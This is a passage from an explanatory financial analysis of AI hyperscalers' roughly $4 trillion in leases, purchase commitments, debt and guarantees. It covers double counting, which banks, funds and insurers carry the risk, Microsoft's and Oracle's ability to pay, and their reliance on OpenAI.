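Rent also counts for less than debt in a bankruptcy. US law limits a landlord's claim for lost future rent to between one and three years' worth, even if the lease had 15 years to run. The limit applies only in bankruptcy, so a solvent tenant still owes the full amount.

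Guarantees are even less comparable, because the company may never pay anything. All-Weather Media noted that Moody's did not expect every commitment to become a cash payment.

Commitments can still cause a company financial trouble. It can usually replace an old bond with a new one when the old one falls due, but it has to pay its electricity supplier in cash. If it is short of money next year, $10 billion of rent and power bills due that year could be a more urgent problem than $10 billion of bonds due in 2050.

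Telecompaper's report mixed categories when it compared Nikkei's $1.65 trillion of uncommenced leases and purchase commitments at five companies with about $1.35 trillion of "combined reported debt". Leung found that the $1.35 trillion was the companies' total liabilities, and that borrowing made up less than a third of it. The commitments were therefore nearly four times the companies' borrowing, rather than slightly more, as the report implied. The correct ratio sounds more alarming, but it too compares undiscounted payments for future goods with money already borrowed.

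### When rent and a guarantee cover the same loan

Suppose an SPV borrows $10 billion at 5% to build a data centre. A hyperscaler agrees to rent it for 15 years at $1 billion a year, or $15 billion in total, and also guarantees the loan. Adding the two promises gives $25 billion.

But the SPV uses the rent to repay the loan. It needs about $963 million a year to clear the debt in 15 years, so nearly all the rent goes to the lenders. The guarantee matters only if the rent stops. The table shows what the hyperscaler would pay if it stopped paying rent at different times, assuming the guarantee then replaces the remaining rent.

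| When the rent stops | Rent paid | Paid under the guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never stops early | $15 billion | Nothing | $15 billion |
| After ten years | $10 billion | $4.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
| After five years | $5 billion | $7.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Before the first payment | Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The hyperscaler never pays more than $15 billion, so the gross count of $25 billion overstates its largest possible payment by $10 billion. A count of the whole industry's obligations could overstate them even more if it also included the SPV's own $10 billion loan, which would bring the total to $35 billion for one $10 billion building.

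A company's rent and guarantee overlap less when it guarantees the building's value instead of the loan. Cape Fear Advisors points out that at Hyperion, for example, Meta could owe both. Deciding how much to subtract therefore requires reading each contract.

Overlaps between rent and guarantees cannot explain much of the $4 trillion. Guarantees make up at most $137 billion of the rebuilt total, so removing all of them, including those with no overlap, would lower it by only about 3%.

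### When one hyperscaler owes another

Contracts between hyperscalers could cause much more double counting. Suppose one hyperscaler agrees to buy $20 billion of computing from another. To provide it, the seller signs a $6 billion lease and orders $10 billion of chips. Adding up the two companies' commitments gives $36 billion, but they owe outsiders only $16 billion, because the other $20 billion is owed by one to the other.

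Cloud computing from other companies is one of the main items in Meta's $454.5 billion of purchase commitments. The total does not show how much Meta has committed to buy from other hyperscalers, so an outsider cannot remove the double counting. If a tenth of all the purchase commitments in the rebuilt total were between members of the group, the double counting would be about $180 billion, more than all the guarantees combined.

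The Fed's group probably has a bigger overlap because it includes two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom. When Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, Microsoft takes on a commitment. Nvidia then takes on another when it orders the parts and factory capacity to make them. The Fed's total can include both, although Microsoft's money helps to pay Nvidia's suppliers. The group the Bank probably used leaves out both chip companies, so it avoids most of this overlap.

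However, subtracting these contracts is not always right. If the first hyperscaler in the example cannot pay its $20 billion, the second still owes $16 billion to its landlord and chip maker. A net total is better for measuring what the group owes everyone else, but the Bank's concern is closer to how many contracts depend on one another, which a gross total shows better.

### What a gross total can measure

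A gross total is most useful for tracking growth, provided the method stays the same. Moody's found that the five companies' off-balance-sheet obligations rose eightfold, from $350 billion in 2023 to $2.8 trillion. Leung used Nikkei's narrower categories and also found an eightfold increase, from $206 billion in the 2022 financial year to $1.65 trillion. Double counting could inflate both the earlier and later totals, but it would have to have grown enormously to explain increases this large.

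Some of the recent growth may still come from more overlap. Moody's found that guarantees rose from $51 billion to $137 billion, and circular deals have become more common. A single total cannot show a trend, so the Bank could make its figure more useful by publishing an earlier one calculated in the same way.

Even in the higher count, borrowing is only about a sixth of the rebuilt total, while purchase commitments are more than two-fifths. Assessing the hyperscalers' obligations therefore requires a close look at their contracts with suppliers as well as the bond market. Guarantees for other companies have attracted a lot of attention but are a small part of the total.

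The companies could pay more than a gross total, although Barr called the Fed's figure a "potential maximum". Meta and Amazon report only the minimum under contracts with variable payments, and the Bank's total probably leaves out future interest on bonds. The published figures do not show whether these omissions lower a gross total by more than overlapping contracts inflate it.

The total also doesn't measure how hard the payments will be to meet, since that also depends on when they fall due. Leung found contracts in Nikkei's total lasting from one to 30 years. Two hyperscalers with equal commitments could therefore be in very different positions, and so could the landlords, suppliers and lenders who depend on them for payment.

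## Which lenders and investors carry the risk

At most about a fifth of the Bank of England's $4 trillion is owed directly to lenders. Hyperscalers have promised the rest to landlords and suppliers. Many of those businesses have borrowed too, so banks, funds and insurers can still lose money if a hyperscaler stops paying.

### Tracing each part of the total

The amounts in the table come from the rebuilt total in the previous section.

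| Part of the total | Amount | Who would go unpaid | Who else could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $430–735 billion | Bondholders and banks | Investors in bond funds |
| Leases | About $1,590 billion | Landlords | The landlords' lenders |
| Purchase commitments | $1,770–1,890 billion | Chip makers, power companies and cloud companies | The suppliers' lenders |
| Guarantees and backstops | $83–137 billion | Mostly creditors of SPVs and developers | Investors in those creditors |

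If a data-centre company goes bankrupt, a bondholder loses the face value of the bond minus whatever the bankruptcy pays out. A landlord loses the missing rent minus what a new tenant pays. A supplier that has not yet delivered keeps its goods, so it loses its profit on the order and any money it spent preparing to fill it. Lenders to the landlord or supplier lose nothing as long as that borrower can repay them from other income.

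If a hyperscaler has guaranteed an SPV's debt, the SPV's creditors can sell the data centre, then claim any shortfall from the hyperscaler. That claim would normally rank alongside the hyperscaler's other unsecured debts, so the guarantee is worth least if the hyperscaler has failed.

Leases and purchase commitments together come to about $3.4 trillion, or 80% to 87% of the rebuilt total. Hyperscalers have promised about $1.8 trillion of this, more than two-fifths of the total, to ordinary suppliers through purchase commitments. The rest is owed to landlords, some of which could reasonably be called financial firms. For example, Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture that will rent Hyperion to Meta.

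### Who loses first

Lenders to the same data centre rarely share losses equally. For example, the owners of a $10 billion site might put in $1 billion themselves and borrow $6 billion from a bank and $3 billion from a private credit fund. The bank has the senior claim, so it is repaid first, then the fund, and the owners get whatever remains. If the tenant leaves while the full $9 billion is outstanding, losses depend on what the site sells for.

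| Sale price | Owners lose | Fund loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $7 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

The fund charges a higher interest rate than the bank because the fund is more likely to lose money. If a hyperscaler guaranteed the site's value, it would take on some of both lenders' risk.

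Hyperscalers and chip makers also carry risk as shareholders, who lose money before lenders do. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that, according to Barr, these companies have invested more than $100 billion in the shares of AI model developers and young cloud companies. The sum is small compared with the investors' balance sheets, but the companies that received it depend on it.

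### What each group holds

The table shows each group's usual position. Individual contracts differ, and one insurer or fund may hold several kinds of claim on the same project.

| Holder | Main AI-related holdings | Usual rank of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Credit lines, construction loans and loans to private credit funds | First claim on a building or a fund's assets; often unsecured when lending to a hyperscaler |
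| Investment-grade bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds | Unsecured, level with other bondholders |
| High-yield bond funds | Developers' bonds and riskier project debt | Ahead of the owners, sometimes behind banks |
| Life insurers and pension funds | Long-term bonds, private SPV debt and stakes in funds | Anywhere from senior debt to the owners' share |
| Private credit funds and business development companies | Loans to developers, computing companies and SPVs | Senior or junior, depending on the loan |
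| Buyers of securitised debt | Notes that data-centre rents repay | Depends on the slice they bought |

The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for banks. It covers US banks with at least $100 billion of assets. In late 2025 these banks had promised about $450 billion of loans to software, energy and semiconductor businesses, which had drawn about $150 billion of that amount.

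The drawn loans averaged 9% of the banks' tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses, and all the promised loans together averaged about 25%. The higher figure matters because a company in trouble often uses up its credit lines before it defaults. But a bank would lose the full 25% only if every borrower drew everything available and repaid none of it, which the Chicago Fed considers highly unlikely.

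The $450 billion is a loose measure of AI lending. It covers whole industries, so a payroll software company counts even if it does little with AI, and it leaves out property loans for data centres. The property data company MSCI counted $14.9 billion of these loans from banks in the year to September 2025. That is less than half of a single $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked sites in Texas and Wisconsin, so either MSCI's count was incomplete or lending has since grown very quickly.

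Most of the banks' weaker borrowers were software companies. About $50 billion of the promised loans to that industry, or 26%, was for companies rated B or below, which means a material risk of default. Companies with those ratings accounted for $15 billion of the roughly $275 billion promised to energy and chip companies. Loans to energy and chip companies still matter because hyperscalers have committed to buy from them. At around a third of the banks, promised loans to the two industries exceeded 20% of tier 1 capital.

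Investors in ordinary bond funds own hyperscaler debt whether or not they chose to invest in AI. The five largest hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding US dollar investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, according to the Bank of England. But they issued more than 15% of new investment-grade debt in roughly the first four months of 2026, so their share of funds that track the market must have been rising. JPMorgan expected technology to overtake US banks as the market's largest sector by the end of 2026.

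High-yield funds are taking on AI debt even faster. AI companies made up 1% of a JPMorgan high-yield index at the end of 2025, but 41% of US high-yield issuance, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and Applied Digital have sold such bonds and used part of the money to build data centres. Their bondholders have no direct claim on a hyperscaler, though TeraWulf's may benefit indirectly from Google's backstop for Fluidstack's rent.

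Life insurers and pension funds like long-term debt because they have to make payments decades from now. AI companies have been taking on more of it, and *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) describes a rising share of AI investment that relies on it. Most AI debt so far has a term of more than ten years and has paid for buildings and their facilities. Loans for chips suit these investors less well, because a loan that matched a chip's useful life would be shorter than most credit investors want. JPMorgan estimates that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, and much of that may have to come from other lenders.

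Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve lists life insurers, which also hold safer debt, among the holders of the riskier slices, along with high-yield bond funds, business development companies and other private debt funds. According to 樊, the largest life insurers also have leverage that is high by historical standards, which leaves them with less capital to absorb losses. Pension funds buy investment-grade bonds and also invest in private credit funds, so one pension fund could hold a hyperscaler's bonds and, through a private fund, lend to that hyperscaler's landlord.

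Private credit funds have moved into AI quickly. The OECD estimated that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These are probably shares of new lending, because AI's share of all outstanding private credit is unlikely to have risen that much in a year. Some funds make senior loans to data-centre developers, while others accept a junior claim for a higher return.

A business development company (BDC) is a US fund that lends to companies, often mid-sized ones. Investors can sell shares in a listed BDC on a stock exchange. In an unlisted one, they have to ask the fund for their money back, and it typically buys back at most 5% of its shares each quarter. Many of these investors are wealthy individuals. A BDC must repay any banks it has borrowed from before it pays investors, so investors lose money first if its loans to companies go bad.

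Banks lend heavily to private credit funds, so a company that borrows from one of these funds instead of a bank may still be using bank money. S&P Global counted $377.5 billion of US bank loans to "business credit intermediaries", a category that includes BDCs, other direct lenders and property investment trusts. Bank loans to all financial companies that do not take deposits grew by about $130 billion in a single quarter, four times as much as banks' other lending did. Both figures cover loans for all purposes, and the AI share could be small.

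Securitisation brings in more investors. Mason (2026) lists asset-backed securities and commercial mortgage-backed securities among the ways data-centre builders raise money. In a typical deal, an SPV collects rent from several data centres and sells senior and junior notes to be repaid from that rent. The rent may come from several tenants, but this offers investors little protection if two or three hyperscalers pay most of it.

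### The largest US banks' exposure of close to $1 trillion

The Federal Reserve estimated in November that the largest US bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to businesses connected with AI. EconoTimes lists these businesses as large technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit vehicles, and utilities involved in financing advanced computing.

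Much of this US bank lending goes to companies outside the Bank of England's $4 trillion total, so comparing the two figures does not show that US banks carry a quarter of that total. Loans to power companies and private credit funds, for example, are those borrowers' debts, not the hyperscalers'.

The clearest overlap is banks' direct lending to hyperscalers. This cannot exceed the hyperscalers' total debt of $430 billion to $735 billion and is probably far less, because they have borrowed so much by selling bonds to other investors. Guarantees to banks would add a little.

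Lenders' exposures and hyperscalers' commitments can also overlap indirectly. In the earlier example, the bank had lent $6 billion to a data centre. If a hyperscaler had agreed to pay $15 billion of rent there, the bank's exposure and the hyperscaler's commitment would both relate to the same site. Subtraction can't remove this overlap, because neither figure is part of the other.

Bank exposure also differs from company debt because banks normally count money they have promised to lend, which the company does not yet owe. Neither Lichtenberg nor EconoTimes specifies how the Fed treated these undrawn credit lines. Including them triples the Chicago Fed's figure for AI-related industries.

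The Chicago Fed's $450 billion and the later $1 trillion cover different entities, so comparing them does not show that exposure more than doubled within a year. The larger figure includes developers, SPVs and private credit vehicles, while the smaller one includes every utility and software company, even those unconnected to AI. Neither covers the worldwide lending of foreign banks such as Japan's MUFG and SMBC, which have helped to finance US data centres.

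An exposure of $1 trillion is not an expected loss. The Fed described the US banking system as sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers the largest banks' exposures. Barr was less concerned about direct losses than about other dangers, because debt behind the investment boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. That is a fair reading of the evidence for banks, but it reveals little about the funds and insurers that hold the riskier debt. The Fed has named these types of holder but has not given an amount for each.

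### What UK banks, insurers and pension funds hold

The Bank of England has published much less about UK holders of AI debt than about the borrowers. In November it judged that the UK banking system had been resilient. The deeper global connections it warned about may matter more to the UK than UK banks' loans to hyperscalers, most of which borrow mainly in dollars.

City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability* quotes the Bank of England's December 2025 estimate that UK banks had £173 billion of "banking book exposures" to private-market funds and to companies with financial backers such as private equity firms. The banking book is mostly loans that a bank means to keep, rather than securities it trades. The estimate has appeared in discussions of AI data-centre debt, but it does not measure AI lending.

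The £173 billion is neither an upper nor a lower limit on UK banks' AI exposure. It would include a loan to a restaurant chain owned by a private equity firm, but leave out a Microsoft bond or a construction loan to a data-centre developer without private equity backing. Lending by the 17 large fund managers that gave the Bank information for its July report also extends well beyond AI. The largest sectors among the UK companies they financed were consumer businesses, financial companies, industrial firms, information technology and healthcare, and even the technology lending need not involve AI.

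The figure is still a useful measure of how closely UK banks are tied to private markets. Some of these banks lost money when the car-parts maker First Brands, the car lender Tricolor and the UK mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions failed. Banks and private lenders had financed all three, none of which was an AI company, and the failures exposed high debts and opaque structures. A bank that lends to a fund can face similar problems if the fund finances a data centre the bank has never examined.

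UK life insurers hold only modest amounts of structured and private credit, but the Bank expects the total to rise. Some insurers plan to buy more, and changes to UK rules have made investing in these assets directly more attractive. US private capital firms have also recently bought two large UK life insurers. AI companies need long-term funding and life insurers want long-term loans to invest in, so AI debt could easily become a larger share of the insurers' assets.

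Insurers may also be exposed less directly through funded reinsurance. In such a deal, an insurer pays a reinsurer, often abroad, to take on a block of future pension payments and the investments meant to cover them. If the reinsurer fails, the UK insurer becomes responsible for the payments again and receives whatever assets the reinsurer had set aside as security, which could include private loans the insurer would not have chosen. UK insurers' use of these deals has been growing rapidly, and in April the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, proposed tighter rules.

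UK pension funds' holdings are harder to estimate. Pension funds probably own hyperscalers' bonds through global bond funds and lend to data centres through private credit funds, where AI is only one investment among many. Neither the £173 billion nor the figures for insurers can be used as an estimate of pension funds' holdings.

Building data centres in the UK could also increase UK exposure. The UK has more planned than any other European country, and the Bank has heard from investors ready to fund them. If a hyperscaler rents one of these sites, its lease would count towards the $4 trillion, while UK lenders might hold the debt on the site.

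### Why the final holders are hard to find

A public bond has a prospectus and a market price, and many funds publish lists of the bonds they own. A private loan may have none of these. Its borrower, lender and adviser know the terms, and a supervisor may learn of the loan only if one of them has to report it.

A large bank often arranges a syndicated loan, in which several lenders each provide part of the money, and then sells part of its own share. The bank named in news reports may therefore hold very little of the loan. Mason notes that smaller banks use these deals to take part in projects they could not finance alone.

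Banks that arrange loans still carry the risk if they cannot sell the loans on. JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread the $38 billion of Oracle-linked loans among more lenders, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which cites the Financial Times. Banks were reaching their internal limits on lending to a single borrower or sector, and some reportedly tried to sell loans to non-banks at a discount.

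A bank can keep loans on its balance sheet but pay investors to cover part of any losses, in a deal called a significant risk transfer (SRT). For example, a bank with $5 billion of data-centre loans might buy protection against the first $500 million of losses. If it lost $800 million, the investors would pay $500 million and the bank would bear the remaining $300 million.

Morgan Stanley held early talks about such a deal for data-centre loans in late 2025, though Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement was not guaranteed. The bank was also considering other ways to hedge or share the risk. Some banks bought credit default swaps on Oracle, which also hedge risk but don't require selling the loans.

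Risk can return to the banking system after a transfer. If the investors in an SRT borrowed from a second bank to invest, that bank could lose money when the investors have to pay out. UK supervisors have been examining proposed SRTs that look complex or weak.

When a fund borrows, its lenders also carry some of the risk. Suppose the private credit fund in the $10 billion example had borrowed $1 billion of its $3 billion from a second bank, using its assets as security. If the site sold for $7 billion, the fund would recover $1 billion and pay it all to that bank. If the site sold for $5 billion, the fund would recover nothing and each bank would lose $1 billion, although the data centre's accounts would show a loan from only one of them. In practice, a fund usually holds many loans, and the second bank could collect from the others.

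The Bank's July data suggest that this kind of borrowing is common but far from universal. Around half of the funds covered, about 180 in private credit and 85 in private equity, had little or no debt secured on their assets. Most used another kind of credit line, secured on money that a fund's investors have promised but not yet paid in. A bank that lends this way relies on those investors, perhaps pension funds and insurers, to pay what they promised. The funds all had investments in UK companies, so the proportions may differ for funds that specialise in data centres.

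The financing has so many layers that financial firms might find it difficult to see all their direct and indirect links to AI companies, as the Bank warned in July. For example, an insurer could check every bond it owns for Oracle's name but miss its stake in a private credit fund whose largest borrower depends on rent from Oracle.

### The data that would close the gap

In August, Gomes (2026) argued in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Fed needed better data on where debts, maturity risks and final exposures lay. The Fed's November estimate for banks was a step towards this. To go further, supervisors would need to connect records, now mostly separate, of who lends to each data centre, who lends to those lenders, and who has agreed to cover the lenders' losses.

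For each project, the most useful record would list the SPV's creditors, the amount and rank of each claim, the repayment dates, and the hyperscaler that pays the rent or provides a guarantee. Without the hyperscaler's name, loans to ten SPVs look like ten separate risks even if Meta is the tenant of all of them.

Some of this would take only small changes to existing reports. Large US banks already give the Fed details of their business loans, but the forms sort borrowers by industry and have no marker for AI. Most data centres are classed as industrial property, so the Chicago Fed could not directly observe how loans to them were performing. Adding a data-centre code and a field for the main tenant would solve much of that problem. The Fed could also divide its $1 trillion by type of borrower and separate drawn loans from undrawn credit lines.

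Exposure through funds would be harder to trace. Supervisors would need to know what each fund has lent to AI projects, which banks lend to the fund and what security those banks hold. Insurers and pension funds would have to report the loans inside the funds they own, rather than just the funds' names. Banks that use risk transfers would report their exposure before and after protection, who sold the protection and whether the seller had borrowed to provide it.

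The Bank is already collecting some of this information from 46 banks, investors and fund managers, in an exercise that tests how private markets would behave under severe stress. But the exercise concentrates on finance for UK companies. It does not focus on infrastructure, commercial property or most lending against assets, which include much of the debt behind data centres. The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

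## Whether the companies can meet the commitments

Whether the hyperscalers can pay their lenders, landlords and suppliers depends partly on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $4 trillion would come to $200 billion a year, only slightly more than Microsoft's operations alone bring in. If a third of it fell due next year, the companies would probably have to borrow heavily.

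A simple test is to divide a company's annual operating cash flow (the cash it collects from customers minus the cost of running the business) by the payments it must make that year. If this coverage ratio is below 1, the company has to use savings, borrow, sell shares or spend less elsewhere.

### Microsoft's payments by year

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists the contractual payments it must make, shown here in billions of dollars.

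| Payment | Year to June 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments | 9.3 | 36.9 |
| Interest on debt | 1.4 | 24.1 |
| Construction | 29.8 | 4.7 |
| Leases | 32.4 | 411.1 |
| Purchase commitments | 169.0 | 25.1 |
| Total | 241.9 | 501.9 |

The lease row includes the $329.1 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Purchases and construction come to $228.6 billion, which is most of the roughly $260 billion that the rebuilt total allows for Microsoft and Oracle together.

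Microsoft's operating cash flow was $182.9 billion in the year to June 2026, which gives a coverage ratio of 0.76 for the following year. Adding its $76.8 billion of cash and short-term investments raises the ratio to 1.07. Microsoft could therefore make every payment due that year without borrowing, even if its business did not grow, but it would have only about $18 billion left, less than the $27 billion it pays in dividends each year.

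Microsoft's cash flow would need to grow by about 32% to cover the payments by itself. It grew by 34% in the year to June 2026, partly because the company paid less tax, which may not happen again. Microsoft also faces a US demand for $28.9 billion in extra tax, plus penalties and interest. It disputes the demand, which is not included in the table.

The ratio of 0.76 is slightly too low because operating cash flow already excludes money spent on interest and operating-lease rent, so including them in the payments due counts them twice. Removing the $1.4 billion of interest and the $6.1 billion of rent on operating leases that have already begun raises the ratio to 0.78. Some purchase commitments probably also cover running costs such as electricity, which would be counted twice too, but Microsoft doesn't give the amount.

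Microsoft's later payments would average about $33 billion a year if spread over 15 years, or 18% of last year's operating cash flow. That looks much easier to meet than the earlier payments, but it leaves out most of the chips Microsoft will want in 2029, which it has not yet ordered. Payments due under signed contracts fall after a year or two, even at a company that plans to keep spending.

### Counting each chip order once

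Suppose a company's capital spending plan for next year consists entirely of $10 billion of chips it has already ordered. The $10 billion appears in both its purchase commitments and its spending plan, so adding the two figures gives $20 billion, twice what the company will pay.

Microsoft plans about $175 billion of capital spending in calendar 2026 and has $241.9 billion of payments due. Adding the two gives $417 billion and a coverage ratio of only 0.44. This would also make Microsoft look far weaker than it is, because much of that total is the same servers and buildings counted twice.

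The safer method is to run two separate tests, one using signed contracts and the other using spending plans. The second test should use the cash a company pays rather than its headline capital spending, which includes some leases. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts Microsoft's capital spending at $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter. Of this, $7.4 billion was for finance leases, which Microsoft will pay for over many years. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment.

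At that pace, Microsoft would pay about $158 billion over a full year. Debt repayments bring the total to $167 billion and the coverage ratio to 1.10. The contract test gives a lower ratio partly because it includes rent and partly because its figure for purchases and construction is about $41 billion higher than the yearly cash spending. That difference probably arises partly because Microsoft's spending will increase during the year, and partly because some of the contracts are for running costs or are orders it could still cancel.

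Microsoft's recent cash flows show that even a very profitable company now has little cash to spare. In the year to June 2026, it had $67 billion left after paying for property and equipment. It spent about $20 billion on other investments, largely to help it buy components, and returned $48.7 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Its cash and short-term investments fell by almost $18 billion.

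樊 reported in October that Microsoft had positive free cash flow, unlike other hyperscalers. A company with negative free cash flow may be choosing to invest more than it earns rather than failing, but it depends on lenders and shareholders to finance its plans.

### Oracle's much thinner cover

Oracle has signed almost as many leases as Microsoft but has much less cash flow. The table is based on the assumption that rent on both companies' leases that have not yet started is spread evenly over 15 years.

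| | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $182.9 billion (year to June 2026) | $20.8 billion (year to May 2025) |
| Cash and short-term investments | $76.8 billion | $31.3 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | $329.1 billion | $260 billion |
| Yearly rent over 15 years | $21.9 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Rent as a share of operating cash flow | 12% | 83% |

Oracle's cash flow figure is a year older than Microsoft's, and its cash flow has probably grown since, so the last row probably overstates the share that the new rent would take. Even if Oracle's cash flow had doubled, the rent would take about 42% of it. Oracle's leases run for up to 19 years, and if they all ran that long, the yearly rent would fall to $13.7 billion.

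Besides paying rent, Oracle has to equip the buildings it rents, and it owes $149 billion of long-term debt, about seven times the cash flow in the table. In December 2025 it raised its capital spending plan for the year to May 2026 to about $50 billion, more than twice that cash flow. This is why it decided to raise money from shareholders as well as lenders.

Calculating a full coverage ratio for Oracle would require the yearly payments and cash flow from its latest annual and quarterly filings. The ratio is unlikely to be close to Microsoft's, because Microsoft could pay the rent on its new data centres from its existing business, while Oracle needs revenue from the data centres to cover most of their rent.

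### How the payments depend on AI revenue

A hyperscaler needs several years of customers to recover what it spends on a data centre. Suppose it buys $12 billion of chips, rents a building for 15 years at $1 billion a year, and spends $500 million a year on power and other running costs. A customer signs up to pay $4.5 billion a year for three years.

By the end of that contract, the hyperscaler has received $13.5 billion and spent $16.5 billion. It still owes $12 billion of rent over the next 12 years, and its chips are three years old. It makes a profit only if the customer renews or it finds another customer, and if the price of computing has not fallen too far.

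Several things could reduce that later income. In their October 2025 note, Bank of England staff listed slow progress in AI, slow adoption, and difficulty getting users to pay. They also warned that a technical breakthrough could let developers do the same work with much less computing, which could hurt the companies that sell it. Some data centres could then stand half empty even if AI were a great success.

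Companies with other large businesses can more easily absorb losses on data centres. Microsoft sells Office subscriptions and Windows licences, and Alphabet and Meta sell advertising. Income from these businesses can cover the rent on a loss-making data centre, at least for a time. Oracle's older database and software business is profitable, but it is small compared with the company's leases.

### Contracted future sales

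Investors often judge a company's future income by its backlog, the sales that customers have signed for but the company has not yet delivered. Companies report this in US accounts as "remaining performance obligations". Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show a commercial backlog of $677 billion on 30 September 2026, up 73% in a year.

That is close to the $744 billion Microsoft must pay under its contracts, but the two figures do not cancel out. Microsoft's backlog includes ordinary software subscriptions as well as AI computing, and the company has to pay staff and other costs from the same income. Some of its commitments are for buildings that will serve customers who have not signed up yet.

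Leases can also last much longer than customer contracts. Microsoft expected about 30% of its June backlog of $678 billion, or roughly $200 billion, to become revenue within 12 months. The backlog's average length was 2.3 years, while some of Microsoft's leases last for 20. In 2035 the company will therefore still owe rent on some of its leases, but most of its current customer contracts will probably have ended.

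On Microsoft's results call for the December 2025 quarter, an analyst pointed out a similar mismatch between contracts, which averaged 2.5 years, and hardware, which depreciates over six (StatementDog, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Management replied that customers had already booked most of the computing from its chips, usually for the chips' entire useful life. The short average would then come mainly from other products, such as annual software subscriptions. This answers the concern about the chips but not about the buildings, which outlast them.

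Microsoft's backlog also stopped growing over the summer, going from $678 billion in June to $677 billion in September, as new contracts only replaced the sales it delivered. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, because large contracts arrive irregularly and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, was 48% higher than a year earlier.

### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

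A backlog's reliability depends on the customers who signed the contracts. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025, according to StatementDog. Its share has probably fallen since, because all of the growth in the June 2026 quarter came from customers other than the leading AI developers, according to *Microsoft*, an investor newsletter post by techstock01. At 40%, OpenAI would still be committed to about $270 billion of future purchases from Microsoft.

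The largest contracts with AI developers date from late 2025:

- OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, as dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) recounts. The two companies extended their partnership again in April 2026, and Microsoft continues to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue.
- OpenAI also agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, according to press reports in September 2025.
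- Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

These are the sums at signing. The companies may have changed the terms since, and some of the computing has already been delivered and paid for.

OpenAI is already one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, about 11% of its total. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the whole of the previous financial year. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an outside estimate that OpenAI provides about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

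OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO. That is a little over two months of revenue at the latest rate. Unpaid bills normally rise with sales, so the increase is not a sign of trouble, but late payment often comes before a default, so the debt is worth watching.

Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI as a customer. Subtracting all $24.1 billion of its OpenAI revenue from last year's operating cash flow lowers its coverage ratio from 0.76 to 0.66. The true effect would be smaller, because Microsoft would save some running costs and could offer the computing to others. Microsoft would lose much more future growth than current income.

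Losing OpenAI's payments could be disastrous for Oracle. The $300 billion contract averages $60 billion a year over five years, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025. It made up well over half of the $523 billion backlog that Oracle reported in December 2025. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on buildings it had leased largely to serve that contract. This largely explains why OpenAI's missed revenue goal hit Oracle's shares and bonds so hard.

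A long contract doesn't guarantee that the customer can pay. OpenAI's two contracts with Microsoft and Oracle total about $550 billion, which it must get from its customers, investors and lenders. If it fell short, its suppliers would probably accept lower or later payments rather than push it into bankruptcy. The backlog would then shrink without a formal default.

### Circular financing

AI developers get some of the money they spend on computing from the companies that sell them the computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer commits to buy $30 billion of computing from it. Even if the developer spends the whole investment on computing, it must get another $20 billion from other investors, lenders or customers. If it uses $3 billion of the investment to pay its staff, it must get $23 billion.

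The cloud company now has $30 billion of contracted sales. To deliver them, it orders $18 billion of chips and signs $6 billion of leases. If the developer spends the first $10 billion on computing and then fails, the cloud company has only got its own money back. Its shares in the developer may be worthless, and it loses the remaining $20 billion of sales, which it had been relying on to help pay for the $24 billion of chips and leases.

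The investment is a genuine exchange, in which the cloud company gets shares that could become very valuable and the developer gets computing it needs. But it becomes a problem when lenders treat the $30 billion of contracted sales as independent evidence of demand. They can judge whether anyone else believes in the developer only by the $20 billion that comes from elsewhere.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best-known real case. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion in funding it had committed to OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises Microsoft's filings. In return, Microsoft holds about 27% of the company. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure.

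Microsoft's funding could cover at most about 5% of that commitment, so at least $237 billion must come from elsewhere. OpenAI did $24.1 billion of business with Microsoft in a single year, nearly twice the total Microsoft had promised to invest. Microsoft's investment therefore does not fund most of its sales to OpenAI.

Looking at one pair of companies can miss a longer loop, in which a chip maker might invest in a developer, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips from the chip maker. According to Faisal, the Bank of England pointed to Nvidia's support for companies across the AI supply chain, which has led to fears of a "Bank of Nvidia". Nobody has published a figure for how much of the money OpenAI spends ultimately comes from its suppliers.

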